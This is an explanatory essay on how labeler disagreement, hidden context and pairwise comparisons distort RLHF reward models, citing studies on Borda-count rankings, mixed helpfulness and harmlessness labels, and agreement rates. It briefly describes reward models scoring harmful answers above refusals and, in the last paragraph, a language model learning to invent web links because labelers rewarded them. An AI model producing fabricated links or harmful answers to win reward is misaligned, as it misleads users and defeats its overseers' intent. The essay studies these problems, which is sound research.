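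The result also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If labelers judged A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the data included three close paraphrases of A, and labelers chose among the four versions at random, A would have more total wins than B when every pair appears equally often. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is likely with language models, which often express the same answer in many ways. Overruled majorities also occur without near-duplicates or uneven sampling, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024).

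Xiao and colleagues partly defend ordinary practice. If each pair has only one label, or the team takes a majority vote before training, every pair has a clear winner in the data, and a response that wins all its pairs will get the highest score. In the example, a large majority vote on each pair would make A the winner, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues want.

The defense is much weaker when each pair has a single label, because the winner in the data may not be the population's favorite. If a different labeler judges each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%. The remaining 24% of the time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so none of them wins both. Xiao and colleagues concede that the good behavior is largely a side effect of developers' reluctance to pay for more than one label.

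### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the voting example is a special case. They define hidden context as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, mood, or choice of criterion. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear, that labels are unlimited, and that the model can give each response any score.

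One of their examples is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by twenty units each. The average benefit is 3.2 units per user. But 80% of users still prefer the response that leaves the grant out, so the reward model scores that response 1.4 points higher.

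A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always better, since it could let a small group with extreme views decide the ranking.

The researchers also tested hidden context in Anthropic's data, where labelers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data gets no information about which question a labeler was answering. The researchers measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safety training, and how often it predicted which response labelers found more helpful.

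| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model often scored a harmful response above a refusal because the response seemed helpful. A version that predicted a range of scores did better when the researchers used the low end of each range, favoring the harmful response 13.4% of the time with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. This is good evidence that mixing two criteria loses important information. It doesn't show how much is lost when labelers answer the same question by their own standards, which is harder to detect.

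*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that comparisons of two responses can't reveal the mix of labelers behind them. The 60–60–100 pattern could come from two groups with fixed rankings, or from a single group whose members choose A over B, and A over C, with an independent 60% chance each time. Rankings of three responses would help distinguish these cases, because in the two-group case anyone who puts A above B also puts it above C. InstructGPT's rankings contained this kind of evidence before the researchers split them into pairs.

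### More than one acceptable response

Chua and colleagues argue that the problem starts earlier, when a project asks for a single winner. A response can lose because it is wrong or because slightly more people preferred another good one. A ranking doesn't distinguish these cases, so a system trained to produce the winner treats a valid alternative as a mistake. The researchers call this "preference-validity compression".

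In their Malaysian study, choosing the most widely accepted response for each of the 107 prompts selected the first response 57 times, the second 36 times and the third only 14 times. Yet a majority accepted the third response on 73 prompts, nearly as many as the first (79) and the second (80).

The tie-breaking method may have exaggerated the contrast. With only three yes-or-no votes per response, ties are common, and the second response received more acceptances overall than the first even though it won far less often. The study also did not train a reward model. A reward model could give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores, and the weaker one would disappear only under strong optimization. The argument is most persuasive as a criticism of collecting data without recording whether the losing response was acceptable.

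### How researchers read the disagreement

Stiennon and colleagues thought it was fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, which fits their view of labeler disagreement as something to reduce. They did not extend this view to tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, as their doubts about researchers' labels show.

Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average labeler was the right target for their own model. They wrote that the judgments of labelers from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group. They also noted that collecting several labels per comparison could help identify where a single model was unlikely to suit everyone, but most of their comparisons had only one label because of cost. They suggested training models that could adapt to different groups, but acknowledged that someone would still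 have to decide which groups.

A 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues, cited by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, objects that a single reward function can't represent a diverse population and that current methods wrongly model differences between people as noise. The survey classes this as a fundamental problem, one that better execution of RLHF won't solve, and cites the 63% to 77% agreement rates from the OpenAI and Anthropic projects in support. The voting example shows that the general objection is sound, but the agreement rates add little to it because near-ties and mistakes could produce the same numbers.

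*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) attributes more of the disagreement to the question labelers are asked. Asking which response is "better" leaves them to decide which principles matter most. For example, if a user feels tired and can't concentrate, a labeler who puts accuracy first, one who wants the user to see a doctor and one who wants to avoid alarming the user could each choose a different reply. In Anthropic's comparisons and another safety dataset, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues found that labelers had a great deal of this latitude and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the labels could closely reproduce the labelers' priorities, but language models trained with those reward models did not necessarily do so. On this account, a project could reduce disagreement by stating its priorities, but it would then be responsible for them.

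In an online discussion, one participant described typical feedback as the work of crowdworkers who think for a few seconds. A member of the WebGPT team replied that the project's contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree and worked from a 17-page manual, and estimated that careful data collection took about a third of the project's effort. The critic conceded that the contractors spent more than a few seconds, but still thought that a few minutes per comparison from briefly trained contractors was a serious limitation.

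This reply makes carelessness a less likely explanation for WebGPT's 73% agreement between labelers, but it doesn't answer the objection about diverse populations. If anything, it suggests that more of the disagreement comes from near-ties and differing standards.

### From an agreement rate to misspecification

The pairwise loss doesn't require labelers to agree, and a unanimous vote would correspond to an infinite score gap. If 73% agreement came from an 84–16 split on every comparison, a gap of about 1.65 points would match each split exactly. A reward model could therefore fit perfectly even with an agreement rate like those OpenAI reported.

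The same average agreement can come from labels that a reward model fits well or badly. In the voting example, where the fit is bad, two labelers agree 52% of the time on A against B, 52% on A against C and 100% on B against C, for an average of 68%. Now take three responses with scores spaced 1.05 points apart, judged by labelers who behave exactly as the loss assumes. They choose the better of two neighbors 74% of the time and the best over the worst 89% of the time. Their average agreement is also 68%, but the scores reproduce the vote split on every pair and rank the responses in the order most labelers prefer. To tell the two datasets apart, a team would need many labels on all three pairs, so that it could compare each split with the model's prediction.

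High agreement doesn't rule out a problem either. Anthropic's researchers didn't expect labelers to check many facts, and found that labelers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. If every labeler had this preference, agreement on such comparisons would be 100% and a reward model could predict each choice correctly, but a language model trained on its scores would learn to invent links.
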